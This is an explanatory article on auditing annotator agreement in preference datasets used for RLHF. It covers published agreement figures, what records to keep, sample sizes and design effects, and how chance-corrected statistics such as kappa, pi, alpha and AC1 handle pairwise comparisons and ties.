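# Auditing Annotator Agreement in Preference Datasets for Language Model Alignment

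## Preference data and what annotator agreement can show

A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate responses and judgments of which response is better. Developers use these datasets to train language models to give answers that people prefer, and to test whether one model's answers are better than another's. The judgments come from annotators, often contractors who work through a labeling company, and annotators often disagree. Auditing annotator agreement means measuring how much they disagree and trying to find out why.

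An audit of annotator agreement usually has no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes preferences as what developers fall back on when they can't judge answers by correctness, such as when they want to know which of two poems is better. An auditor can mark a mathematics answer right or wrong, but with poems can check only which one annotators chose and whether they would choose it again.

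### One comparison, from the screen to the model

The unit of the dataset is the comparison: one prompt with two responses, shown to an annotator who says which is better and sometimes by how much. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, in words a child can follow. Response A is warm and vivid, and explains that the sky takes its color from the sea. Response B explains, rather drily, that air scatters blue light more than red. The annotator picks A. (A is false, which will matter below.)

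Annotators may have more than two options when comparing responses. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Before training, developers commonly reduce these ratings to which response won, discarding the strength of the preference.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The contractors wrote example answers for the model's first round of training. They also ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

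Those pairs train a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score rA and response B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

With rA = 1.5 and rB = 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators would choose A. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result.

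Training adjusts the scores until predictions fit the labels. At a gap of 1, each label for A contributes a gradient of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability of A) that widens the gap, and each label for B contributes a gradient of 0.73 that narrows it. If 73 annotators chose A and 27 chose B, these gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1. If all 100 chose A, the gap keeps growing unless something else in training limits it. Disagreement therefore pulls the reward model's scores together. This effect is hard to see in a dataset with one label per comparison, because every comparison looks unanimous.

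In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a set of human labels to guide training on many more responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most 60,000 labels to guide two million training episodes, in each of which the reward model scored one response.

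Direct preference optimization uses the same labels but trains the model on them directly, without a reward model, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model.

### Four questions under one word

"Agreement" can refer to any of four measurements, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

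If one annotator picks A in the sky comparison and a second picks B, they disagree with each other. To measure this kind of disagreement across a dataset, the auditor needs an overlap set, meaning comparisons deliberately given to more than one annotator. If the first annotator sees the same comparison three weeks later and switches to B, that is a failure of self-agreement, which comparing different annotators would not isolate. A physicist would pick B, so annotators who all consistently pick A agree with each other and with themselves but not with experts.

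Annotators can also drift, meaning that they stop applying their own past standard. If the whole team favors A in January and B in June, agreement within each month may be excellent even though the label's meaning has changed. Ziegler and colleagues observed drift in an early version of their project, which asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The scores moved during training as annotators adjusted to the model's changing output.

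### Reliability and validity

Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated), but on its own it is weak evidence of validity (whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture).

If five annotators who all half-remember the story about the sea are given the sky comparison, all five choose A. Every one of the ten pairs of annotators agrees, so the agreement rate is 100%. By this measure the label is as reliable as possible, but training on it pushes the reward model to score a false answer above a true one.

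Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Their instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. By majority vote of three, annotators preferred the model's summary to the human-written reference on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the source's first three sentences to the reference even more often.

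Copied sentences are usually true, which may explain why annotators favored them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on the human summaries. But accuracy does not obviously explain why annotators ranked the copies above human-written summaries. The researchers' explanation was that copying is very easy to check, so annotators who looked mainly for copying could work fast. They concluded that the annotators had measured a different quality from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn.

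When a comparison has one right answer and two annotators choose opposite responses, exactly one of their labels is wrong. If they agree on 73% of such comparisons, at least 13.5% of their labels are wrong, which is half of the 27% disagreement. High agreement sets no matching upper limit on wrong labels, as the example of the five annotators shows. The calculation does not apply to the poem, because it has no right answer and some of the disagreement about it is a difference in taste.

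### The first published figures

Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to report annotator agreement for language model training. Their annotators, hired through Scale AI, saw four responses at a time and picked the best. To measure agreement, the researchers collected answers from five different annotators for 5% of the queries. They also labeled a sample of 100 queries themselves and agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

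The paper gives conflicting agreement figures for its hired annotators. The main text reports that researchers and hired annotators agreed 38% of the time on sentiment (choosing the happiest continuation of a story) and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. A table in the appendix gives those same figures for pairs of hired annotators, and 44% and 38% for a researcher paired with a hired annotator. The table's margins of error are two points for pairs of hired annotators and five points for pairs that include a researcher. The table is probably right, because it lists all three kinds of pair side by side and the appendix explains how the researchers estimated the agreement rates.

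In the summary figures, hired annotators agreed with each other (46%) more often than with the researchers (38%), as one would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers did not. The margins of error are too wide for this to be strong evidence, but it is consistent with the copying explanation.

Reported agreement was much higher three years later. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a held-out group who labeled none of that data. The team had given a screening test only to the first group. The difference in agreement is larger than the margins of error, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill. The held-out group may also have had easier comparisons.

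The agreement rates of 38%, 46% and 73% come from tasks with different numbers of options, so the higher figure does not show that annotation improved. Two people who guess will agree half the time on two options and a quarter of the time on four. A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, which addresses that part of the problem.

Agreement rates also depend on which responses annotators compare and how many they see at once. Suppose one response out of four is clearly the best and the other three are equally good. If annotators choose according to the reward model's formula, extended to four options, a 60% four-way agreement rate means that each annotator picks the favorite about 76% of the time. If the same annotators saw these responses in pairs, they would agree 83% of the time on pairs that include the favorite and 50% on pairs that do not, for an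 average of 66%. The same annotators can therefore produce a rate of 50, 60, 66 or 83%, depending on the comparison. InstructGPT's figures are most naturally read as pairwise rates, since the team split its rankings into pairs. If so, the 60% four-way rate among Ziegler's researchers and the 73% rate among InstructGPT's annotators could reflect about the same consistency.

### Who can audit, and what they can see

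The developer that buys the labels is in the best position to audit them. It has the prompts and responses, knows which model version generated the responses, can see how the labels affect the reward model, and can pay for repeated labels. However, it often cannot see how the vendor arrived at the labels.

Ziegler and colleagues are unusually open about how Scale screened the annotators who labeled their data. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these known-answer questions into freelancers' work, continually estimated each person's performance, and removed those who did badly. The customer did not see this screening. An agreement rate calculated on the delivered labels therefore reflects the annotators who passed the filter. Because the filter favored agreement with the trusted group, that rate is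 probably higher than it would have been among everyone who did the work. The filter was also slow, and the researchers were training the model while the labels came in, so by the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels could already have been used to train the reward model.

The vendor, by contrast, knows who the annotators are and how they scored on its tests, but it does not normally see the trained model. It is also evaluating its own product.

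Outside researchers have the least access to preference data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. Official disclosures add little. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but gives no agreement figures and does not specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. OpenAI describes part of GPT-5.5's training data as information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, which may or may not include preference labels. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data, including human annotation, as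 not disclosed.

Research papers often omit agreement statistics too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers that found none in most of their methodology sections. Outsiders who want to audit preference labels mostly have to use public research datasets and hope that the commercial ones resemble them.

### Where human labels are still used in 2026

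Much of the training that once depended on annotators no longer does. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of training. In one such task for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a computer compiles the model's program, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, so there are no annotators whose agreement could be audited.

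AI feedback replaces annotators with a language model that chooses between the two responses. This is much cheaper, but a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives this risk as the reason many systems keep some human supervision.

Human preferences matter most for qualities that no test can check, such as tone and general helpfulness in conversation. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes training several specialist "teacher" models and distilling them into one student. The teacher for chat and human preferences, trained mainly by RLHF, received 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. Its training included newly collected preference data, but the description of this teacher omits who labeled the data.

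The origin is clearer for a smaller model in the same family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that is itself a language model, trained to reproduce preference rankings and helpfulness scores. Its training data combined HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and part of a public set of human votes from the comparison site Arena. Annotators' judgments, including their errors, can thus pass into an automated judge that scores responses no annotator will read.

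Anthropic also still pays people for this work. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers it engages through data work platforms. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the broader claim that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, even though it also notes that these companies disclose little about the process. Lambert more cautiously says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

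## Records, repeated labels and sample size

An auditor can measure disagreement only if the developer kept each annotator's label. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice is to collect three to five labels per item and merge them into one before releasing the data. An auditor can learn no more about disagreement from the merged label than from a single annotator's label.

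### What to record

A developer should settle what to record before the first label arrives, because most of it is impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

| Record | What an auditor cannot do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Per-annotator labels, from before any vote or averaging | Calculate agreement at all |
| Anonymous annotator identifier | Measure self-agreement, compare annotators, or allow for one person labeling many comparisons |
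| Timestamps for opening and submitting each comparison | Look for drift or rushed work |
| Display order | Separate a preference for a response from a habit of picking the first one |
| Guideline version and rating format | Tell a change in the annotators from a change in their instructions |
| Source model of each response | Tell worse annotation from harder comparisons |
| Vendor and pricing | Trace a shift in the labels to a change of workforce |
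| Removed labels, with the reason | Calculate agreement as it was before filtering |

An annotator's identifier can be anonymous, but it has to stay the same from batch to batch. If a vendor issues new identifiers every month, one person whose judgment changes between months looks like two people who disagree.

Display order may affect which response annotators prefer, and it is easy to overlook. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that annotators preferred response A 43% of the time and response B 37%. The A responses were probably better, because the same annotators also scored them higher when rating each response on its own. Without those separate ratings, the gap could equally have come from a habit of choosing whichever response came first. Most projects don't have a second set of ratings, so they need to shuffle the display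 order and log it.

Records should include how annotators were paid as well as the vendor's name. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020) warn in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a Bloomberg guide, that paying by volume may encourage speed, while a flat rate with quality targets may encourage better labels.

Published documentation is rarely this detailed. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires dataset submissions to include machine-readable metadata covering responsible AI. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for such metadata in 602 dataset papers, using a language model for most of the reading. More than 90% of the papers described the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave even the period of collection, whereas an auditor looking for drift needs a date for every label.

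### What public datasets keep

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators per comparison | Individual labels public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's HH | 169,352 | 1 | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | Yes, but not at first |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | up to 3 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

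The figures for HH, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment at Meta. They call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompt, although MultiPref already had four labels per comparison. The HelpSteer3 figures are from NVIDIA.

MultiPref also keeps annotator identifiers, which *ResponseRank* (2025) used to group the labels by person. *ResponseRank* reports 227 annotators, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 189. Anyone with the identifiers can check the number by counting them.

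PRISM has detailed records, but they cannot be used to calculate an agreement rate because only one participant wrote the prompts and scored the responses in each conversation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) stored a pseudonymous identifier for each participant, the time and length of each conversation, and the model behind each response. The stored order of the responses is random and does not match the order on screen, so position effects cannot be measured. The closest case to overlap is a cluster of 14 participants who all asked whether God exists, but each of them rated the responses in their own conversation.

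HelpSteer2 has the overlap, but its first release contained only aggregated scores and left out the samples with high disagreement. The *Diverging Preferences* study later published the individual annotations, including those for the omitted samples, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* added direct preference judgments. Both were public before *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), which incorrectly states that HelpSteer2 offers only aggregated scores, with no pairwise preferences. Jha also says that PRISM and HelpSteer2 cannot support a comparison of annotator pools because they discarded annotator identity. This is wrong for PRISM, which kept its identifiers and lacks only the overlap.

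### A complete procedure: OpenAI's summarization project

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an OpenAI team collected and checked some 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. In an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues had found that annotators rewarded copied sentences. The new team tried to hold annotators much closer to the researchers' own standard.

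The researchers first judged many pairs of summaries alongside a few hired annotators and discussed disagreements before writing instructions. They then recruited more widely through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had picked and why. Only annotators who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

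In the main work, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The team used this pool to measure agreement between annotators and to find disagreements to discuss with them. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves to measure how well each annotator matched them. They paid annotators by the hour, regardless of output, and dismissed the weakest performers.

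To detect drift, the team included in most batches a baseline comparison between summaries from a supervised model and summaries written by Reddit users. A change in how often annotators preferred one type would have suggested that their standard was changing, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

Annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs, which were two samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning, to about 80% on the easiest, which compared a supervised model's summary with the human-written one. Because agreement varies this much with the source of the summaries, the record should include the source model.

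Researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. That figure is weak evidence of reliability, because labels given after discussion are not independent. An auditor should save every label before discussion starts.

Where enough annotators had labeled the same comparison, taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority would have matched the researchers 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The shortfall suggests that annotators tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, where extra votes do not help much. The team usually bought one label per comparison anyway, to cover more comparisons.

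Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure of were less useful than confident ones, but including them still worked better than leaving them out. Dropping the annotators with the poorest agreement did not help either. So a low agreement rate is worth investigating, but on its own it is a weak reason to delete labels.

### Drawing the overlap set

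Stiennon and colleagues used their shared pool for teaching as well as measurement. That makes sense when the aim is to improve the annotators, but feedback on shared questions could raise agreement on those questions above the level in the rest of the data. An audit needs an overlap set that nobody discusses until the batch is finished.

Before labeling begins, the auditor should sort the comparisons into strata, which are groups that probably differ in difficulty, such as different topics, languages or pairs of source models. The auditor then draws this set at random from within each stratum and sends each comparison in it to a second annotator, also chosen at random. The second annotator sees the same screen as the first and does not know that anyone else has the comparison. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of language models that yield to false medical claims, used a similar design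 to check a model's verdicts against two human annotators. It used 480 items, six in each of 80 strata.

An auditor can oversample small strata in the overlap set, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose a batch is 80% easy pairs, on which annotators agree 80% of the time, and 20% hard pairs, on which they agree 65% of the time. The batch's true agreement rate is 77%. An auditor who collects second labels on 200 pairs of each kind and takes a plain average gets 72.5%. Weighting each stratum's rate by its share of the batch gives 77%.

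When some comparisons look suspicious, an audit should treat suspicion as another stratum. It should relabel a large share of the flagged comparisons and a small random share of the others, then weight the results. Suppose a reviewer flags 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and agreement would be 55% on those and 75% on the rest. The rate for the whole batch is 73%, but relabeling only the flagged comparisons would give 55% and no information about errors the reviewer missed.

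A milder version of this bias arises when a project adds a fourth and fifth annotator only where the first three disagree, as HelpSteer2 did. Five labels make ten pairs of annotators and three labels make three, so pooling all the pairs gives the contentious comparisons more than three times the weight of the others. Using only the first three labels avoids this. Leaving out samples with high disagreement, as HelpSteer2's first release did, biases the agreement rate upward instead.

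### Ratings or comparisons

Annotators can compare two responses directly or rate each one separately, and developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this assumption in a study for the 2025 CoMeDi workshop on annotator disagreement, using 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Two annotators judged each item. The 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order.

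Neither ratings nor comparisons clearly produced higher agreement. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included strength of preference. When the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference, counting equal ratings as no preference, annotators agreed 54% of the time, versus 59% when they compared the responses directly. With 720 items, a five-point gap is at the edge of what chance would produce, so the study does not rule out a modest advantage for comparisons.

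*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) found a larger gap, with 57.3% agreement on comparisons and 44.2% on absolute scores. However, those rates count matches on two different kinds of label. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this problem by converting the ratings first.

The more important result for an auditor is that annotators disputed different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of strongly disputed items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same annotator judged the same item in both formats, they expressed the same preference only 60% of the time. If a project switches format halfway through, its agreement rate may hold steady even though annotators now dispute a largely different set of items.

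### How many comparisons to label twice

For an agreement rate p, measured on n comparisons with two labels each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, close to the rate both OpenAI projects reported, a sample of 400 doubly labeled comparisons has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 77%. That is precise enough to describe a batch as a whole. Spreading the 400 comparisons evenly over ten strata leaves 40 in each, with a standard error of 7 points, which is much too imprecise to describe individual strata.

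Comparing two batches takes more data, since both rates are uncertain. The number needed in each batch is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a fall from 73% to 68%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.2176) / 0.0025, or about 1,300 doubly labeled comparisons per batch. With 400, the auditor would detect that fall about one time in three. Detecting a ten-point fall takes about 340 comparisons per batch, while detecting a three-point fall takes about 3,500. Slow declines may be easier to see on a control chart, which plots successive batches against the limits of ordinary variation.

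Labeling 1,300 of 10,000 comparisons a second time adds 13% to the labeling cost. These comparisons then account for 2,600 of the 11,300 labels, or 23%, somewhat more than the 10 to 20% that Stiennon and colleagues took from their shared pool.

Two labels per comparison are enough to estimate the agreement rate across a dataset, but they are weak evidence about any single comparison. If 80% of all annotators would choose A, two of them will disagree 32% of the time, and even if annotators are evenly split, two of them will agree half the time. Identifying the comparisons that divide people takes many more labels on each, as with the 2,582 Community Alignment prompts that have at least ten annotators.

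All these sample sizes assume that each doubly labeled comparison is a separate piece of evidence. Usually it is not, because the same people label many comparisons, and one careless annotator lowers agreement on all of theirs. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by a design effect, which *Why LLMs Give In* used to allow for having 48 items on each medical question:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

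Here m is the number of items in a cluster, and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Suppose 26 separate pairs of annotators each label 50 comparisons, for a total of 1,300, and ρ is 0.02. The design effect is 1.98, so the 1,300 comparisons give about as much precision as 660 independent ones. Restoring the intended precision takes about 2,600 comparisons from 52 pairs of annotators. Giving more work to the original 26 pairs can't restore it, because their effective sample size stays below 26 / 0.02 = 1,300 however much they label. The correction is too large if the same pairs label both batches in the same proportions, because their steady habits then largely cancel out of the difference between the batches.

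Comparisons that share a prompt cluster too. In InstructGPT's data, 1,300 pairs could come from as few as 37 rankings of nine responses.

Pandita and colleagues measured how clustering affects the number of human labels needed to tell which of two models is better. In one of their datasets, annotators had labeled social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. When the analysis accounted for those batches, the number of labels needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight metrics and doubled on three others. Clustering also raises the number of labels needed to estimate agreement rates, though not necessarily by the same multiples.

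To estimate the uncertainty in an agreement rate, the auditor draws annotators and comparisons at random, with replacement, from the dataset, recalculates the rate, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the rate is, accounting for the fact that the same annotators label many comparisons. This works only if each annotator has one identifier across all their comparisons.

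## Choosing and calculating an agreement statistic

The agreement rate is the simplest statistic in an audit and the raw material for the others. For two annotators, it is the number of comparisons on which they gave the same label, divided by the number that both of them labeled. With more annotators, the auditor counts pairs. If m people label a comparison, and n_A of them choose A and n_B choose B, the agreement on that comparison is

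[n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

A two-to-one split scores 1/3, since one of the three pairs agrees. The rate for the dataset is the average over comparisons.

Lucky agreement depends not only on the number of labels to choose from but also on how common each one is, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. If 95% of labels are "safe", two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time. Most chance-corrected coefficients therefore have the form

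coefficient = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p is the agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0. The difficulty is pₑ. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement*, nobody observes it. It comes from a model of how annotators would label if they were guessing, and the coefficients differ mainly in that model.

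### Models of chance

In the crudest model, annotators guess evenly among K labels, so pₑ = 1/K. Cohen's kappa instead uses how often each of two annotators actually gave each label:

pₑ = Σ (first annotator's share of label k) × (second annotator's share of label k)

Scott's pi pools the two annotators' labels first:

pₑ = Σ (pooled share of label k)²

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to any number of annotators. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much confusion in later papers. Auditors who report "kappa" should specify which one they used.

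The two models give different results when annotators use the labels at different rates. Suppose a strict annotator marks 70% of a set of responses as harmful and a lenient one marks 40%. Both mark the same 35% as harmful and the same 25% as not harmful, so they agree on 60%. Cohen's chance rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, which gives a kappa of 0.26. The pooled share of "harmful" labels is 55%, so Scott's chance rate is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, which gives a pi of 0.19.

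For most audits, the lower figure is the relevant one. The auditor measures agreement on an overlap set to judge the rest of the dataset, where only one annotator, who might be strict or lenient, labeled each item. Differences in strictness make those labels less repeatable, which is why Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients. Cohen's kappa suits questions about two particular annotators. The choice matters less as the number of annotators grows. In an earlier study with 18 annotators, Artstein and Poesio found that the pooled and individual versions never differed beyond the third decimal place.

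Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels and dealt them out again. When annotators all label everything and the labels have no order, alpha is pi with a small-sample correction:

α = 1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − π)

where n is the total number of labels. A recent guide gets this wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, writes that for two annotators, unordered labels and no missing data, alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The original sources contradict this. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call alpha "asymptotically equal" to Scott's pi, and Artstein and Poesio derive the same result. With 1,000 responses in the example above, alpha is 0.19, like pi.

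Comparing agreement statistics on a very small table could mislead. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) calculates an alpha of 0.095 for ten items labeled by two people. On the same table, Cohen's kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048. Alpha is close to kappa here only because its correction for small samples happens to be about as large as the gap between kappa and pi.

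Alpha and weighted kappa can both count some disagreements as worse than others, which matters when annotators record the strength of a preference. "A is slightly better" is closer to "B is slightly better" than to "B is much better". Weighted kappa has the same form as alpha:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

To get Dₒ, the auditor multiplies the share of comparisons that received each pair of labels by the distance between those labels, then adds up the results. Dₑ is the same sum with the shares that Cohen's model predicts. The distance between the labels at positions k and l is usually |k − l| (linear weights) or (k − l)² (quadratic weights). Alpha can also use the squared difference, or an ordinal distance for scales whose steps may be unequal. To get the ordinal distance between two ranks, the auditor counts the labels annotators gave that fall between them, adds half of those at each of the two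 ranks, and squares the total.

The choice of distance can change alpha substantially. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 with the nominal distance, which ignores the order of the scale, and 0.76 with the ordinal distance, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Anyone who reports alpha for a preference scale therefore has to state which distance they used.

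Gwet's AC1 rests on a different idea, which is that annotators guess only on cases they find hard. Its chance term is

pₑ = Σ s_k(1 − s_k) / (K − 1)

where s_k is the pooled share of label k. This is the product of two quantities: an estimate of how often annotators guess, taken from how evenly the labels are spread, and the 1/K chance that a guess produces agreement. The more lopsided the labels, the less guessing the formula allows for. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the term can never exceed 0.5, whereas the chance term in kappa can approach 1.

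AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales. Each pair of labels gets a weight from 1 (identical) down to 0 (furthest apart), and p becomes the average weight over the observed pairs. The chance term is

pₑ = T × Σ s_k(1 − s_k) / [K(K − 1)]

where T is the sum of the weights for all K × K combinations. If only identical labels have any weight, T equals K and the formula reduces to AC1.

| Statistic | Model of chance | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scale |
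| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | None | Two, or all pairs | Uses the pairs that exist | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator guesses at their own rates | Two | Loses any comparison that either one skipped | No |
| Weighted kappa | Same as Cohen's kappa | Two | Same as Cohen's kappa | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Everyone guesses at the pooled rates | Two or more | Needs the same number of labels on each comparison | No |
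| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels come at random from the pool | Two or more | Allowed | Yes |
| AC1 | Lopsided labels mean less guessing | Two or more | Allowed | No |
| AC2 | Same as AC1 | Two or more | Allowed | Yes |

### What is peculiar about comparisons

In most annotation, the labels mean something. "Harmful" is the same category on every item. In a comparison, "A" means only that a response appeared in the first position. If the software shuffles the order, each response is equally likely to be A, so an annotator's labels will come out at about half A and half B whatever that person prefers. The chance rate is then 0.5 under every model described above, and without ties all the unweighted coefficients reduce to

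κ = 2p − 1

If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement rate of 73% gives a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.46. For forced choices in random order, the much-debated choice of coefficient makes almost no practical difference.

A mild lean toward one position barely changes the result. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators favored one position 54% to 46%, excluding ties, which raises the chance rate from 0.500 to 0.503.

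Position habits distort the statistic more through the agreement rate itself. Suppose two annotators have no preference on 20% of comparisons and always pick the first response in those cases, and that they agree on 75% of the others. If both see the same order, they agree on 80% overall. If the second annotator sees every pair reversed, they agree on 60%. Kappa corrects little of this difference, because the chance rate in the first case is only 0.52. An auditor who suspects this habit can reverse the order for one annotator on a random half of the overlap set and compare agreement between the two halves.

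The auditor also has to choose how to code the labels, which affects kappa but not the agreement rate. Suppose every comparison sets a new model against an old one, annotators agree 73% of the time, and each prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the labels are coded by position, the chance rate is 0.5 and kappa is 0.46. If they are coded as "new" and "old", the chance rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is 0.16. The first kappa measures agreement on which response is better, compared with coin flips. The second measures agreement on which comparisons the old model wins, beyond what annotators would reach by favoring the new model at a fixed rate. A developer training a reward model usually wants the first, and an audit should name the coding it used.

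A common storage format puts the chosen response in one column and the rejected response in another. Every label is then "chosen", so the chance rate is 1 and the formula for chance-corrected agreement becomes zero divided by zero. If each annotator has a separate row, the auditor can match the text of the responses and find the cases where two annotators made opposite choices. If the dataset has only one merged row per comparison, the auditor can't recover these disagreements from it.

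### Ties

When annotators can declare a tie, the auditor must decide how to count ties. Suppose two annotators judge 100 comparisons. Both choose A on 30, both choose B on 30, and both call a tie on 6. They choose opposite responses on 10. On the other 24, one calls a tie and the other picks a response, and these 24 are split evenly between the annotators and between A and B.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate | Kappa |
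| --- | --- | --- |
| A tie is a third label | 66% | 0.46 |
| A coin flip replaces each tie | 75% | 0.50 |
| A tie is halfway between A and B (linear weights) | 78% | 0.55 |
| Drop every comparison with a tie | 86% | 0.71 |

The labels are the same in every row. Dropping ties gives the highest agreement because it removes the 30 comparisons that at least one annotator found too close to call. The result is still a useful measure of how often annotators prefer the same response when both have a preference, and this may be what matters most if the developer also drops ties before training. But it ignores disagreement about whether one response is better at all, and it gives higher scores to teams that call ties freely.

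Treating a tie as halfway between A and B seems the best default, because two annotators disagree less when one chooses A and the other a tie than when one chooses A and the other B. The auditor should choose a rule before seeing the results and report the share of ties alongside the agreement coefficient. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in how often annotators choose a tie for a change in how well they agree.

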